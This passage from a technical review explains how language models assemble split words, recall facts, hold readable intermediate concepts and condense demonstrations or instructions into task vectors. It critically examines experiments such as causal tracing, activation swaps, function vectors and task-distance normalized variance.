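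### Assembling a word from its pieces

Tokenizers split many words into pieces, so a model first has to put them back together, a process called detokenization. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied this process in Llama2-7B by artificially splitting words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, such as "table" into "ta" and "ble". They measured success by the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the last piece and the state for the whole word at layer 30 of 32. Among the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, the model's top next token matched the one for the whole word 78 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent in the lowest fifth. After "advance" plus "d", for instance, the model proposed "raft", as if the "d" had begun a new word.

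One experiment separated the role of attention from that of the feed-forward part by pairing splits that work with splits that fail. The split "po" + "or" works and "err" + "or" fails. Both end in the same piece, so only attention can bring the difference to the last position. Copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) from the successful run into the failed one closed 53 percent of the gap between them. The split "fo" + "lder" works and "fo" + "od" fails. These share the first piece, so attention has almost no difference to bring to the last position. Copying the attention output closed 1 percent of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output of the same layer closed 53 percent. Attention thus brings in a signal about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward part combines it with the last piece.

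The attention effect is largely specific to split words. In ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", the same intervention closed only about 6 percent of the gap. Words split into more pieces take more layers, with the middle pieces passing information along. The state at the last position had closed 80 percent of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words.

Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in all twelve models they tested. Models that encode relative positions by rotating the vectors inside attention needed one to five layers, while models that add a learned position vector at the start needed five to ten. The method needs a whole-word token to compare against, so it cannot test names like "Michael Jordan", which usually don't have one.

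### Looking up facts at the name

In the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", attention at each position covers only that token and earlier ones. At "Jordan", the model therefore has access to "Michael Jordan" but not to "plays the sport of". Any lookup there happens without information about which fact is needed, so a useful lookup would retrieve several facts, such as basketball and Chicago.

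*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealised version of the process. An attention head copies information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Feed-forward layers there combine the two names and add facts about the person. Another head later copies "basketball" to the last position.

This account comes from two studies of GPT models. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "Space Needle" in a prompt about its city, so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle". They then restored one hidden state at a time to its original value and measured how much of the correct answer's probability came back.

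Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the single state at the last subject token after layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. States at the last token of the prompt also mattered, but in later layers, where attention contributed more. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts at the subject's last token, and that attention then copies the result to the last position in the prompt.

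They tested this by changing a single feed-forward matrix so that the model would, for example, place the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) showed that editing weights elsewhere can change a fact too, so a successful edit does not confirm where the model originally stored it.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how information moves to the last position. They blocked attention from that position to chosen earlier positions over several consecutive layers of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 correctly answered prompts per model. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other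 words, which express the relation, in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45 percent. The last position therefore receives information about the relation ("plays the sport of") before it receives facts about the subject (Jordan).

When the logit lens was applied to the last subject token in the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens were words that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", they included "Marvel", "Tony" and "Stark". Switching off ten consecutive feed-forward layers early in GPT-2 XL cut this share by about 88 percent, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30 percent.

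In 68.2 percent of the prompts, at least one attention update to the last position had the model's answer as its top token. In these cases, that answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the state at the subject, so attention selects one fact among many instead of copying whatever is most prominent. The ranks depend on the logit lens, which is unreliable in early layers, but the blocking experiments do not use it.

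These results, like the label slots in the film prompt, count against the strong sufficiency claim that one vector at the last position holds everything.

### Later corrections to the recall account

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still calls this account canonical, though later work has refined it. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) confirmed in GPT-J that feed-forward layers at the last subject token matter most for recall. It also found that attention at that token has a strong effect in the earliest layers, and attributed this to the model recognising a name made of several tokens.

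*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that models recall a fact by adding several contributions rather than through a single lookup. Some heads at the last position attend mainly to the relation and raise the scores of many possible answers, whatever the subject. After "plays the sport of", such a head would raise the scores of sports in general. Suppose the name adds 2 to the logits of "basketball" and "Chicago", while the relation adds 2 to "basketball" and "tennis". Then "basketball" has 4 and the others have 2, which makes it about 7.4 times as likely as either, although neither contribution singles it out. Replacing the outputs of the top relation heads with those from other prompts did not reduce performance on average, so these heads depend little on the subject. They also explain why wrong answers of the right type often rank high.

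Some facts change over time, so in the prompt "In 2002, Michael Jordan played for the", the year determines which team is correct. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found two routes for this information in four open-weight models. The year can influence the state at the name, or information about the year can go directly to the last position, where feed-forward layers turn it into a preference for the right answer. The contributions of the two routes add up, and the models use both for most prompts. The state at the name can therefore hold facts already adjusted to earlier context.

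*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the causal tracing across 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models followed the established pattern, but in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention at the last subject token had a larger effect than the feed-forward layers. The paper concludes that these models store facts in attention. However, noising early attention barely reduced the effect of restored states. The support came from a different test, which set the attention updates at that token to zero. This would also stop the model from joining "Michael" to "Jordan", so recall would suffer even if the feed-forward layers stored every fact.

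Diffusion language models provide further evidence that content stays at the subject. These models fill in masked positions, and their attention runs in both directions, so the subject's position can receive information from the words after it. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), restoring states at the subject was effective until about layer 24, while restoring the state at the masked position became effective only around layers 25 to 28. One-way attention therefore cannot be the only reason that models keep content at the subject until late layers.

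### Content that is neither prompt nor output

Like the Mars question, "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" has an unspoken intermediate step, here the spider. The Jacobian lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests whether the model uses this content by exchanging "spider" for "ant". If $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the lens directions for the two words, and $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the state's coordinates along them, the exchange gives

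$$h' = h + (a_s-a_t)(v_t-v_s).$$

The swap leaves everything outside these two directions unchanged. Applying it at every position changed the top answer from "8" to "6". Across 50 two-step prompts, with random replacements from the same category, the answer matching the replacement ranked first in 54 percent of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The model can also use the same direction to answer several questions. Swapping the "France" direction for the "China" direction changed the capital, language and continent that the model gave. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps put the expected answer first. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, perhaps because the model doesn't compute with the lens directions for small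 numbers.

The researchers call the set of states that a few lens directions can build the J-space. In the middle layers, about 25 directions are active at a typical position, and they account for less than 10 percent of the variance in the hidden states. To see whether this small part matters, the researchers built another representation of each intermediate concept without the lens. They averaged hidden states over prompts that imply the concept in different ways, subtracted the average over all concepts, and split the result into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. These were the results on 90 two-step prompts:

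| Part of the concept exchanged | New answer ranked first |
|---|---|
| Inside the J-space | 61 percent |
| Outside the J-space | 28 percent |
| Outside, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 6 percent |

Only about 10 to 15 percent of the concept vector's variance was in the J-space. Variance-based measures, such as matrix-based entropy, can therefore mostly reflect content that has little effect on the answer.

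In arithmetic problems, several intermediate results appear in order across the layers. On "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens applied to Opus 4.5 ranked 21 highest at about 71 percent of depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching also supports this order, since it located the steps at the same depths.

### Two steps or vector arithmetic

A successful swap doesn't by itself prove that the model works in two steps. For "the capital of the country where sushi originated", the model might add a general direction for Japanese things to a direction for capitals, without ever using "Japan" to look up "Tokyo". "Japan" would then show up in the lens only because it shares the Japanese direction.

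In the simplest version of this explanation, each word is a sum of two parts:

$$v_{\text{Japan}}=j+n,\quad v_{\text{Tokyo}}=j+k,\quad v_{\text{China}}=c+n,\quad v_{\text{Beijing}}=c+k,$$

where $j$ and $c$ stand for the two nationalities, $n$ for "country" and $k$ for "capital". Then

$$v_{\text{China}}-v_{\text{Japan}} = c-j = v_{\text{Beijing}}-v_{\text{Tokyo}}.$$

Swapping the countries and swapping the capitals would push the hidden state in the same direction, so both swaps should start to work at about the same depth. The same prediction follows if the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8".

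In Sonnet 4.5, however, swapping the intermediate took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, with a median gap of about 17 percent of the model's depth. This is good evidence against vector arithmetic as the general explanation. But because the gap is a median, the model may still solve some prompts that way, especially when the intermediate and the answer are closely related words.

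### The readable band of layers

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* places this content between about 38 and 92 percent of the way through Sonnet 4.5's layers. Near the start of this band, the lens readings narrow to a few tokens, and the same tokens start to persist across neighbouring positions. In one test, the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly". At the fragment "ook", the lens showed "fruit" and "orange" in the middle layers. In the last few layers, it showed the next token, "edly".

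The noisy readings before 38 percent might only mean that the lens fails there. To check for a change in the model itself, the researchers replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings,

$$(1-\alpha)e_B+\alpha e_A,$$

and increased $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in 40 sentences with 16 pairs of countries. They measured where the resulting hidden state lay between the states for the two unmixed countries, without using the lens. In early layers, the state moved gradually as $\alpha$ increased. From about 38 percent of depth, it stayed near one country and then switched abruptly to the other.

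Something in the model does change at that depth, but the test does not show that earlier layers lack usable concepts. In other models, the R-lens gives clearer readings in those earlier layers. The lower edge of the band is best taken as the point where the Jacobian lens starts to work well and the model resolves an ambiguous token to one meaning.

### What survives without this content

To suppress the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at every position across a band of layers. They kept the directions for any of the model's ten most likely output tokens, to avoid deleting the answer. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell from near perfect to near zero. Ordinary text prediction changed much less.

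Results on 14 tasks were similarly uneven. Performance was almost unaffected on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification, grammaticality judgments and finding answers in a given passage. It fell well below the level of the smaller Haiku 4.5 on translation, summarisation, analogies and open trivia questions. Performance on school mathematics problems dropped less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

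When tested on factual knowledge, the model could still choose among given answers after the ablation but had trouble producing them. One possible reason is that the ablation spares the ten likeliest next tokens but not words the model will need a little later, which would hurt free text more than a choice between options. Sparing those tokens may also help with sentiment classification, the task in the film prompt, because "positive" and "negative" would normally be among them at the final colon.

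A more targeted test avoids comparing different kinds of task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the question that followed. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect an inserted French sentence. The pattern held across eight passages. The model must therefore hold information about the language in more than one form, and it does not always use the form a lens can read.

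### Later tokens and planned responses

In an idealised model, a single last-position state identifies the whole prompt, but this does not show how much of the prompt later layers can use. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) provided an early measurement with GPT-J-6B. For the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", it tested whether the state that leads to "New" also contains "York".

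In one experiment, researchers copied a model's hidden state into the end of an unrelated prompt and let the model continue. When that prompt consisted of ten vectors trained to bring out the state's information, the model predicted the token after the next one with up to about 48 percent accuracy. This accuracy peaked in the middle layers, whereas accuracy for the immediate next token peaked in the last layer. The method also supplied the token in between, which could explain part of the success, but guessing from that token alone was right only 20.1 percent of the time. The test used one model and only positions where its next-token prediction was correct.

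Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained small probes on the states at the end of a prompt to predict properties of the response before the model had generated any of it. These included its length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal in a story, and the multiple-choice answer the model would give after an explanation. The probes beat random guessing on every classification task, and in fine-tuned models their predictions of length and steps correlated strongly with the actual values. Length and steps were easiest to predict from middle layers, and the animal and the answer from later ones.

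Such a probe could predict response length from a record of the request, without detecting a plan, because a request for a detailed explanation makes a long response likely. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the models use the information that the probes detect.

There is evidence that language models plan rhymes ahead. After "The soldier marched into the night", Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a second line ending in "coming fight", and the Jacobian lens showed "fight" at the start of that line. When Anthropic researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, so the planned ending influenced the words leading up to it.

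### A prompt in a single inserted vector

Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation*, tested capacity by replacing an entire instruction with one vector. They ran a prompt such as "Given a country, return its capital" through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and collected the states $h_i$ at layer 12. A small trained network gave each state a weight $w_i$, and the weighted sum

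$$v=\sum_{i=1}^{T}w_i h_i$$

replaced the state of a placeholder token at layer 2 in a new run. The model then received "Italy" without the instruction. Its own weights stayed fixed.

The network learned from eight kinds of task, including capitals, currency codes and antonyms. The tests used new wordings and new items for these tasks, plus three tasks it had not trained on. Accuracy was as follows:

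| Input in place of the instruction | Trained tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder only | 34.0 percent | 18.5 percent |
| One vector | 85.4 percent | 63.0 percent |
| Full instruction | 86.9 percent | 95.0 percent |

On the trained tasks, the vector did almost as well as the full text. But telling eight tasks apart takes only 3 bits, so this doesn't require much capacity. The larger loss on new tasks gives a better idea of what the method preserves of an unfamiliar instruction. The network most often gave the greatest weight to a word that named the target. In 85 of 100 rewordings of a question about a company's industry, that word was "industry", "field" or "sector".

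The trained network selects states from every position and adds them up to form the vector. The experiment therefore shows that the model can use a condensed prompt, but it doesn't show that the model normally gathers the prompt into one vector by itself. Moving the vector from layer 12 to layer 2 also gives it ten extra layers of processing, and early insertion worked best.

Ardoin and colleagues ran a harder test on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with four answer options. They compressed each question into a vector and left only the options as text, so each vector had to carry different content. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 77 percent of the test questions and 93 percent of the training questions correctly. The vector is the same size in both cases, so the gap comes from how well the learned weights generalise, not from a lack of room.

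## How demonstrations and instructions are condensed into a task representation

Ardoin and colleagues needed a trained network to condense an instruction into one vector. Yang and colleagues argue that language models do this kind of condensing by themselves, turning a dialogue into a representation of its emotion. Jiang and colleagues argue that the models condense demonstrations into a representation of the task, and the evidence for this claim is much stronger.

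### A direction for each emotion

Yang and colleagues worked with Llama 3.1 8B and Empathetic Dialogues, a collection of short conversations, each labeled with one of 32 emotions. To find a direction for "joyful", they gave the model joyful dialogues, each with two different prompts. One prompt told the model to infer the dialogue from the perspective of "joyful", the other from the perspective of a randomly chosen emotion such as "angry". Both asked for a reply that starts with "Emotion:" and then names the emotion.

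Subtracting one run's hidden state from the other's, at the same layer and generated token, cancels much of what the dialogue contributes. Because the difference still contains noise, the researchers collected many such differences and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most. They used that direction to represent "joyful" at that layer.

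Similar emotions had similar directions. For example, "excited" was closer to "joyful" than "annoyed" was to "caring", which suggests that the directions are related to meaning. But the two prompts also differ in a word the model can copy into its reply, so the direction may represent the word the model is about to write rather than an emotion it detected in the dialogue. The similarities don't distinguish between these explanations, because the words "excited" and "joyful" are also close in meaning.

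### Mutual information after a projection

For each dialogue, Yang and colleagues projected the hidden state $h_j$ of every token onto the direction $e$ of the correct emotion, and added up the results:

$$z = \sum_j \frac{h_j\cdot e}{e\cdot e}\,e = c\,e.$$

The result is a single number $c$ times the direction $e$. They used a nearest-neighbour method to estimate how much information $z$ shares with $e$ and with the $z$ of layer 0. Both estimates fluctuated in the early layers. From layer 12 to layer 28, the information shared with layer 0 gradually fell and that shared with the emotion direction gradually rose. They concluded, in terms of information bottleneck theory, that the model compresses the dialogue towards its emotion.

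The correct label determines which direction the state is projected onto. Suppose the direction for "joyful" is (1, 0), the direction for "angry" is (0, 1), and a state that has nothing to do with emotion is (0.3, 0.8). The projection is (0.3, 0) if the dataset's label is "joyful" and (0, 0.8) if it is "angry", so the projection reveals the label even though the model has contributed nothing to this. As long as $c$ is not zero and no two emotions share a direction, the exact mutual information between $z$ and $e$ therefore equals the entropy of the labels at every layer, which is 5 bits for 32 equally common emotions, and cannot rise between layers 12 and 28. The rising estimate must have another explanation, perhaps that the projected states of different emotions move further apart and become easier for a nearest-neighbour method to separate.

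The falling curve is also weak evidence of lost information, because projection keeps only one of 4,096 coordinates. A model could move the wording of the dialogue into the other coordinates without losing any of it.

Yang and colleagues also repeated the calculation with broader "emotion spaces". Each space is a single direction, the average of the directions for the $k$ most similar emotions. At $k = 32$, this average is the same for every dialogue, so it has zero mutual information with any variable. Yet they report that the mutual information keeps changing in this setting. Shuffling the labels before projecting would be a simple check. If the estimate still rose from layer 12 to layer 28, the rise would have nothing to do with the emotion in the dialogue.

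### Adding the correct emotion to the reply

The second half of the proposal concerns the reply. Yang and colleagues counted reading the prompt as step 0 and the generated tokens as steps 1 to 5. At chosen steps, they added the direction of the correct emotion to the hidden states or subtracted it. Without either change, the model named the correct emotion for 35.35 percent of the dialogues.

| Steps changed | Accuracy after subtracting | Accuracy after adding |
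|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.13 percent | not given |
| 0 to 3 | 14.13 percent | not given |
| 4 and 5 | 11.41 percent | 81.92 percent |
| 0, 4 and 5 | 3.01 percent | not given |

They report that adding the direction at step 0 made no significant difference, and conclude that the model already compresses the dialogue well. They conclude from the large gain at steps 4 and 5 that the model has difficulty decompressing it.

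This second conclusion does not follow, because adding the direction of the correct emotion supplies the answer. The model could then write the right word even if its hidden states had contained no information about the emotion. A useful control would be to add the direction of a wrong emotion. If the model then named that emotion about 80 percent of the time, the intervention would be determining the answer regardless of what the model had read.

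A test of decompression needs a direction that the experimenter chooses without looking at the label. For example, one could train a probe on the prompt's hidden states, use it to predict an emotion for each new dialogue, and add that emotion's direction at steps 4 and 5. If accuracy rose far above 35 percent, the states must have held usable information about the emotion that the model had failed to express. However, the labels include near-synonyms such as "afraid" and "terrified", and a trained probe could learn which of them the annotators tended to prefer. The model cannot infer this preference from the prompt, so some of its errors may be failures of neither compression nor decompression.

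Yang and colleagues also tried a method that does not use the correct label. They retrieved similar dialogues and added the directions of those dialogues' labels to the hidden states, which raised accuracy from 29.55 percent with ordinary in-context learning to 43.69 percent. This method differs from the earlier intervention in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that most of the increase to 81.92 percent depended on using the correct label.

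The timing of the effect may also simply reflect the reply format. The reply has to begin with "Emotion:", so the name of the emotion comes a few tokens in, probably around steps 4 and 5. Changing steps 1 to 3 in addition to step 0 made no difference, which is consistent with the model writing only the fixed opening at those steps. With a longer opening, the critical steps should come later.

Subtracting the direction at step 0 is better evidence. It changes only the prompt's states, yet accuracy falls by more than half, so the reply must depend on those states. To show that it depends on this direction in particular, one would have to subtract random directions of the same length and compare the results.

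### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a single hidden state can stand in for a set of demonstrations. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model should answer "Yellow". They proposed that the first $L$ layers turn the demonstrations $S$ into a vector $\theta$ that represents the rule, and that the remaining layers apply this rule to the query $x$:

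$$\theta = \mathcal{A}(S), \qquad \text{answer} = f(x;\theta).$$

In an ordinary run, these two parts are hard to separate. The early layers have access to the query, so $\theta$ could already contain "Yellow", and the later layers have access to the demonstrations, so they may not need $\theta$. The experiment avoids both problems with two runs:

1. The model receives "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", with "Plum" as a dummy query. The experimenter saves the hidden state at the last arrow after layer $L$. This is the task vector $\theta$.
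2. The model receives only "Corn →". The experimenter overwrites the state at the arrow after layer $L$ with $\theta$ and lets the remaining layers finish.

If the model now answers "Yellow", it must have got the rule from $\theta$. Across 18 tasks, including translation, capitals, plurals and simple operations on letters, this procedure kept about 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy the models reached with demonstrations. Without demonstrations or a task vector, they reached only 10 to 20 percent. The seven models had 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, and the best layer for the LLaMA models was at a similar intermediate depth regardless of size.

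Hendel and colleagues also inserted a task vector into prompts that demonstrated a different task. The later layers could have used the demonstrations again, but the output mostly matched the vector's task. When the demonstrations called for the next letter and the vector for uppercase, the model gave the uppercase letter for 77 percent of queries. A vector for the first item of a list overrode demonstrations of the last item 78 percent of the time, and a vector for the "-ing" form of verbs overrode demonstrations of the past tense 95 percent of the time.

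This seems to conflict with *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, in which a head at the last position reads from label slots. The difference may come from the tasks. A model that already stores the capital of France only has to infer that the prompt is about capitals. In a classification prompt, it may also have to retrieve which label goes with which class, most naturally from the demonstrations.

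Task vectors from different demonstrations and dummy queries formed one cluster per task in LLaMA 7B. Some vectors could also be partly read with the logit lens. In LLaMA 13B, the top ten tokens for French-to-English translation included "English", along with apparently unrelated ones such as "Mason".

### Function vectors and instructions

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024) builds a task representation from the outputs of a few attention heads instead of a whole hidden state. The experimenter first averages each head's output at the last position over many prompts for the same task. Then comes a search for the heads that matter. In prompts with shuffled labels, which no longer convey the task, the experimenter replaces one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and records how much the probability of the correct answer rises. The function vector $v_t$ for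 task $t$ is the sum of the averages $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ over the set $\mathcal{H}$ of the most effective heads:

$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell,j)\in \mathcal{H}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}.$$

Adding the function vector $v_t$ to the residual stream makes the model perform the task in a new prompt. A task vector instead overwrites the state at one position.

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) applied the same procedure to written instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". Instructions have no demonstration labels to shuffle, so they used three other kinds of uninformative prompt: token sequences with about the same probability under the model as the instruction, passages from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks. The resulting vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20 percent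 to above 50 percent in the best models.

The Llama models condense demonstrations and instructions through partly overlapping sets of heads. In two versions of Llama-3.2-3B, seven of the 20 most effective heads for demonstrations were also among the 20 most effective for instructions. In two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, only four were. Even four is far more than chance, since two random sets of 20 from that model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 heads on average. Different heads can write similar vectors, so a small overlap in heads does not by itself prove that the two representations differ.

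Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which could mean that each contains information the other lacks. As a control, Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice. For some models and tests, this worked about as well as adding the two different vectors, so part of the benefit comes from a stronger intervention.

### Task-distance normalized variance

Jiang and colleagues measured the condensing directly, without inserting anything. At each layer, they collected the hidden states $h_{i,t}$ at the last position for $N$ prompts of each task $t$. The within-task variance is the average squared distance from the task's mean $\bar h_t$:

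$$\mathrm{var}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert h_{i,t}-\bar h_t\rVert^2.$$

Task-distance normalized variance (TDNV) compares this spread with the squared distance between the means of different tasks:

$$\mathrm{TDNV} = \sum_{t}\sum_{t'\neq t}\frac{\mathrm{var}_t+\mathrm{var}_{t'}}{2\,\lVert \bar h_t-\bar h_{t'}\rVert^2}.$$

A low value means that prompts for the same task have similar states and that the tasks are far apart. Suppose there are two tasks with two prompts each, and every state is a single number:

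| Layer | Next letter | Uppercase | Variance of each task | Squared distance of means | TDNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0, 2 | 10, 12 | 1 | 100 | 0.02 |
| Late, version A | −4, 6 | 6, 16 | 25 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Late, version B | 0, 2 | 2, 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.50 |

In the middle layer, each of the two terms in the sum is $(1+1)/(2\cdot 100) = 0.01$. The value rises to 0.50 in both late versions, in version A because the prompts within each task spread out, and in version B because the two tasks move closer together. A rising TDNV therefore does not always indicate expansion.

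The default model was Deepseek-coder-7B, with 100 prompts per task and 15 demonstrations per prompt. Five tasks used single letters (copy, next letter, previous letter, two letters ahead, uppercase), and five used short lists (first item, last item, length, and the first or last item in uppercase). In both groups, TDNV fell through the earlier layers and rose through the later ones. The same U-shape appeared in Llama 3, Pythia, GPT-J and Mamba models. Mamba does not use attention, so the pattern does not depend on it.

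Jiang and colleagues then compared TDNV with two measures of accuracy. Task-vector accuracy is the share of queries that the model answers correctly when it receives a task vector from a given layer instead of demonstrations. Early-exit accuracy is the share of full prompts for which the logit lens ranks the correct answer first at that layer. Task-vector accuracy rose as TDNV fell and peaked near the layer where TDNV was lowest. After that, it declined, while early-exit accuracy, which had been low, rose quickly.

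The agreement makes sense if the state at the last position first represents the task and then the answer. A vector from a late layer would already contain the answer to the dummy query, so inserting it into a prompt about corn would carry over "Purple". Late vectors also fail partly because the model has fewer layers left in which to apply the rule. Low early-exit accuracy in the middle layers may partly reflect the logit lens's difficulty in decoding them. Even so, the peak in task-vector accuracy comes from an intervention, which makes TDNV more than a description of how points are arranged. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar order for classification, in which query states become separable early and align later.

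### Training, model size and noisy demonstrations

A randomly initialised network has a flat TDNV curve. Jiang and colleagues followed Amber, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints, and saw the U-shape appear and deepen during training. The pattern therefore does not come from the architecture or the measure alone.

Among Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, the larger ones reached a lower minimum and solved more of the tasks, both with demonstrations and with task vectors. All of these models are very small by current standards. The correlation also does not show whether better condensing makes a model more accurate or whether larger models are better at both.

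Wrong answers in the demonstrations raised TDNV at every layer. Accuracy hardly changed with up to 40 percent of the demonstrations wrong, but dropped rapidly beyond that. When all of them were wrong, the U-shape disappeared, as expected, because random pairs do not define different tasks that would move the means apart.

Jiang and colleagues explain the tolerance for noise by noting that the minimum TDNV stayed below 1 up to about 40 percent noise, so the variance within tasks was still smaller than the distance between them. But 1 is not a natural threshold. With five tasks, the formula adds up 20 terms, so a total of 1 is an average of only 0.05 per pair of tasks.

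A wrong demonstration near the end of the prompt raised TDNV and lowered accuracy more than one near the beginning. When measured at the arrow in each demonstration, the effect was largest right after the wrong demonstration and shrank as correct ones followed. The model seems to keep a running estimate of the task that each new example can correct.

### Why more demonstrations give a tighter cluster

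More demonstrations lowered TDNV at every layer. To explain this, Jiang and colleagues split the task vector from $K$ demonstrations into three parts:

$$h_i(K) = \mu(\infty) + \underbrace{\mu(K)-\mu(\infty)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{h_i(K)-\mu(K)}_{\text{variation}}.$$

Here $\mu(K)$ is the average task vector over many prompts with $K$ demonstrations, and $\mu(\infty)$ is the value it would approach with unlimited demonstrations. The bias is the remaining influence of the model's prior from before it processed any demonstrations. The variation comes from which demonstrations a prompt contains.

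Their theoretical argument uses a single layer of simplified attention, in which the output is an average of one contribution $a_i$ from each demonstration and one contribution $a_q$ from the query:

$$h(K) = \frac{1}{K+1}\left(a_q+\sum_{i=1}^{K}a_i\right).$$

For a fixed query and independently drawn demonstrations with mean contribution $\mu$ and variance $v$, this gives

$$\text{bias} = \frac{a_q-\mu}{K+1}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{K}{(K+1)^2}\,v.$$

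With 1, 4 and 15 demonstrations, the bias falls to 50, 20 and about 6 percent of its starting value, and the variance is 0.25, 0.16 and 0.06 times $v$. For large $K$, both shrink roughly as $1/K$. Jiang and colleagues found about the same rate in the most compressed layer of the real model. Repeating the same demonstrations, which adds no independent examples, left accuracy and TDNV almost unchanged.

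The query has to be fixed because the weight of each demonstration in this attention layer depends on it. Prompts with different queries would approach different limits, so the variance between them would not shrink to zero, however many demonstrations they contained.

The trend is also not universal. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found that the variance of task vectors generally fell with more examples in Gemma 3 models but tended to rise in some Qwen3 models. They measured only the variance, so its ratio to the distance between tasks could still have fallen in those Qwen3 models.

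### Whether the late rise has to happen

Prompts for the same task usually have different answers. After "c", the next letter is "d", and after "m" it is "n". The final hidden states must differ enough for the unembedding to produce "d" in one case and "n" in the other, so a model that gathers all next-letter prompts in one place has to spread them out again before the end. If $p_y$ is the share of the task's prompts with answer $y$, and $\bar h_{t,y}$ and $\mathrm{var}_{t,y}$ are the mean and variance of their states, the within-task variance splits into

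$$\mathrm{var}_t = \underbrace{\sum_y p_y\lVert \bar h_{t,y}-\bar h_t\rVert^2}_{\text{between answers}} + \underbrace{\sum_y p_y\,\mathrm{var}_{t,y}}_{\text{within the same answer}}.$$

Suppose half of a set of prompts like the film example contain favourable reviews and half contain hostile ones. If the final values average 5 for the favourable group and −5 for the hostile group, each with a variance of 1, the total variance is 26, and 25 of that comes from the difference between the two answers. Any model that answers correctly will show some variance between answers at the end. In this situation, we can conclude from a late rise in TDNV that the model responds to the query, but we learn little about how.

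*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) makes a similar separation on theoretical grounds. It considers sequences in which the next token depends only on the task and the current token, and argues that a well-trained model's hidden state should also depend only on these two factors after a long context. Averaging the hidden state over tokens gives the task vector, and the remaining variance within a task comes from the current token.

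In the letter tasks, though, the rise may not be forced. Jiang and colleagues state that all of these prompts used the same query and differed only in their demonstrations. With "c" as the query, the five tasks call for "c", "d", "b", "e" and "C". Each task then has a single answer, and each answer belongs to a single task. A model could answer perfectly with tightly clustered states right up to the last layer, much as image classifiers tend to cluster each class more tightly with depth. (A later passage of the paper speaks of averaging over different queries, so the set-up may have varied between experiments.)

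If the query really was fixed, the rise needs a different explanation from the paper's, which is that later layers expand the representation to incorporate the query. Using the same query in every prompt cannot by itself make the states differ. Perhaps the model gives "d" a high probability after some demonstrations but ranks "C" a close second after others. Or the representations of different tasks may move closer together, as in version B of the example, because the final states all stand for single letters.

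One could distinguish these possibilities by plotting the variance and the distance between tasks separately, and by grouping prompts by both task and answer. If states with the same task and the same answer still spread out in the later layers, something other than the answer is expanding. The ICLR 2026 version of the paper, *From Compression to Expression*, calls the second stage "expression" instead of "expansion". That term is safer because it describes what the early-exit accuracy shows without implying anything about variance.

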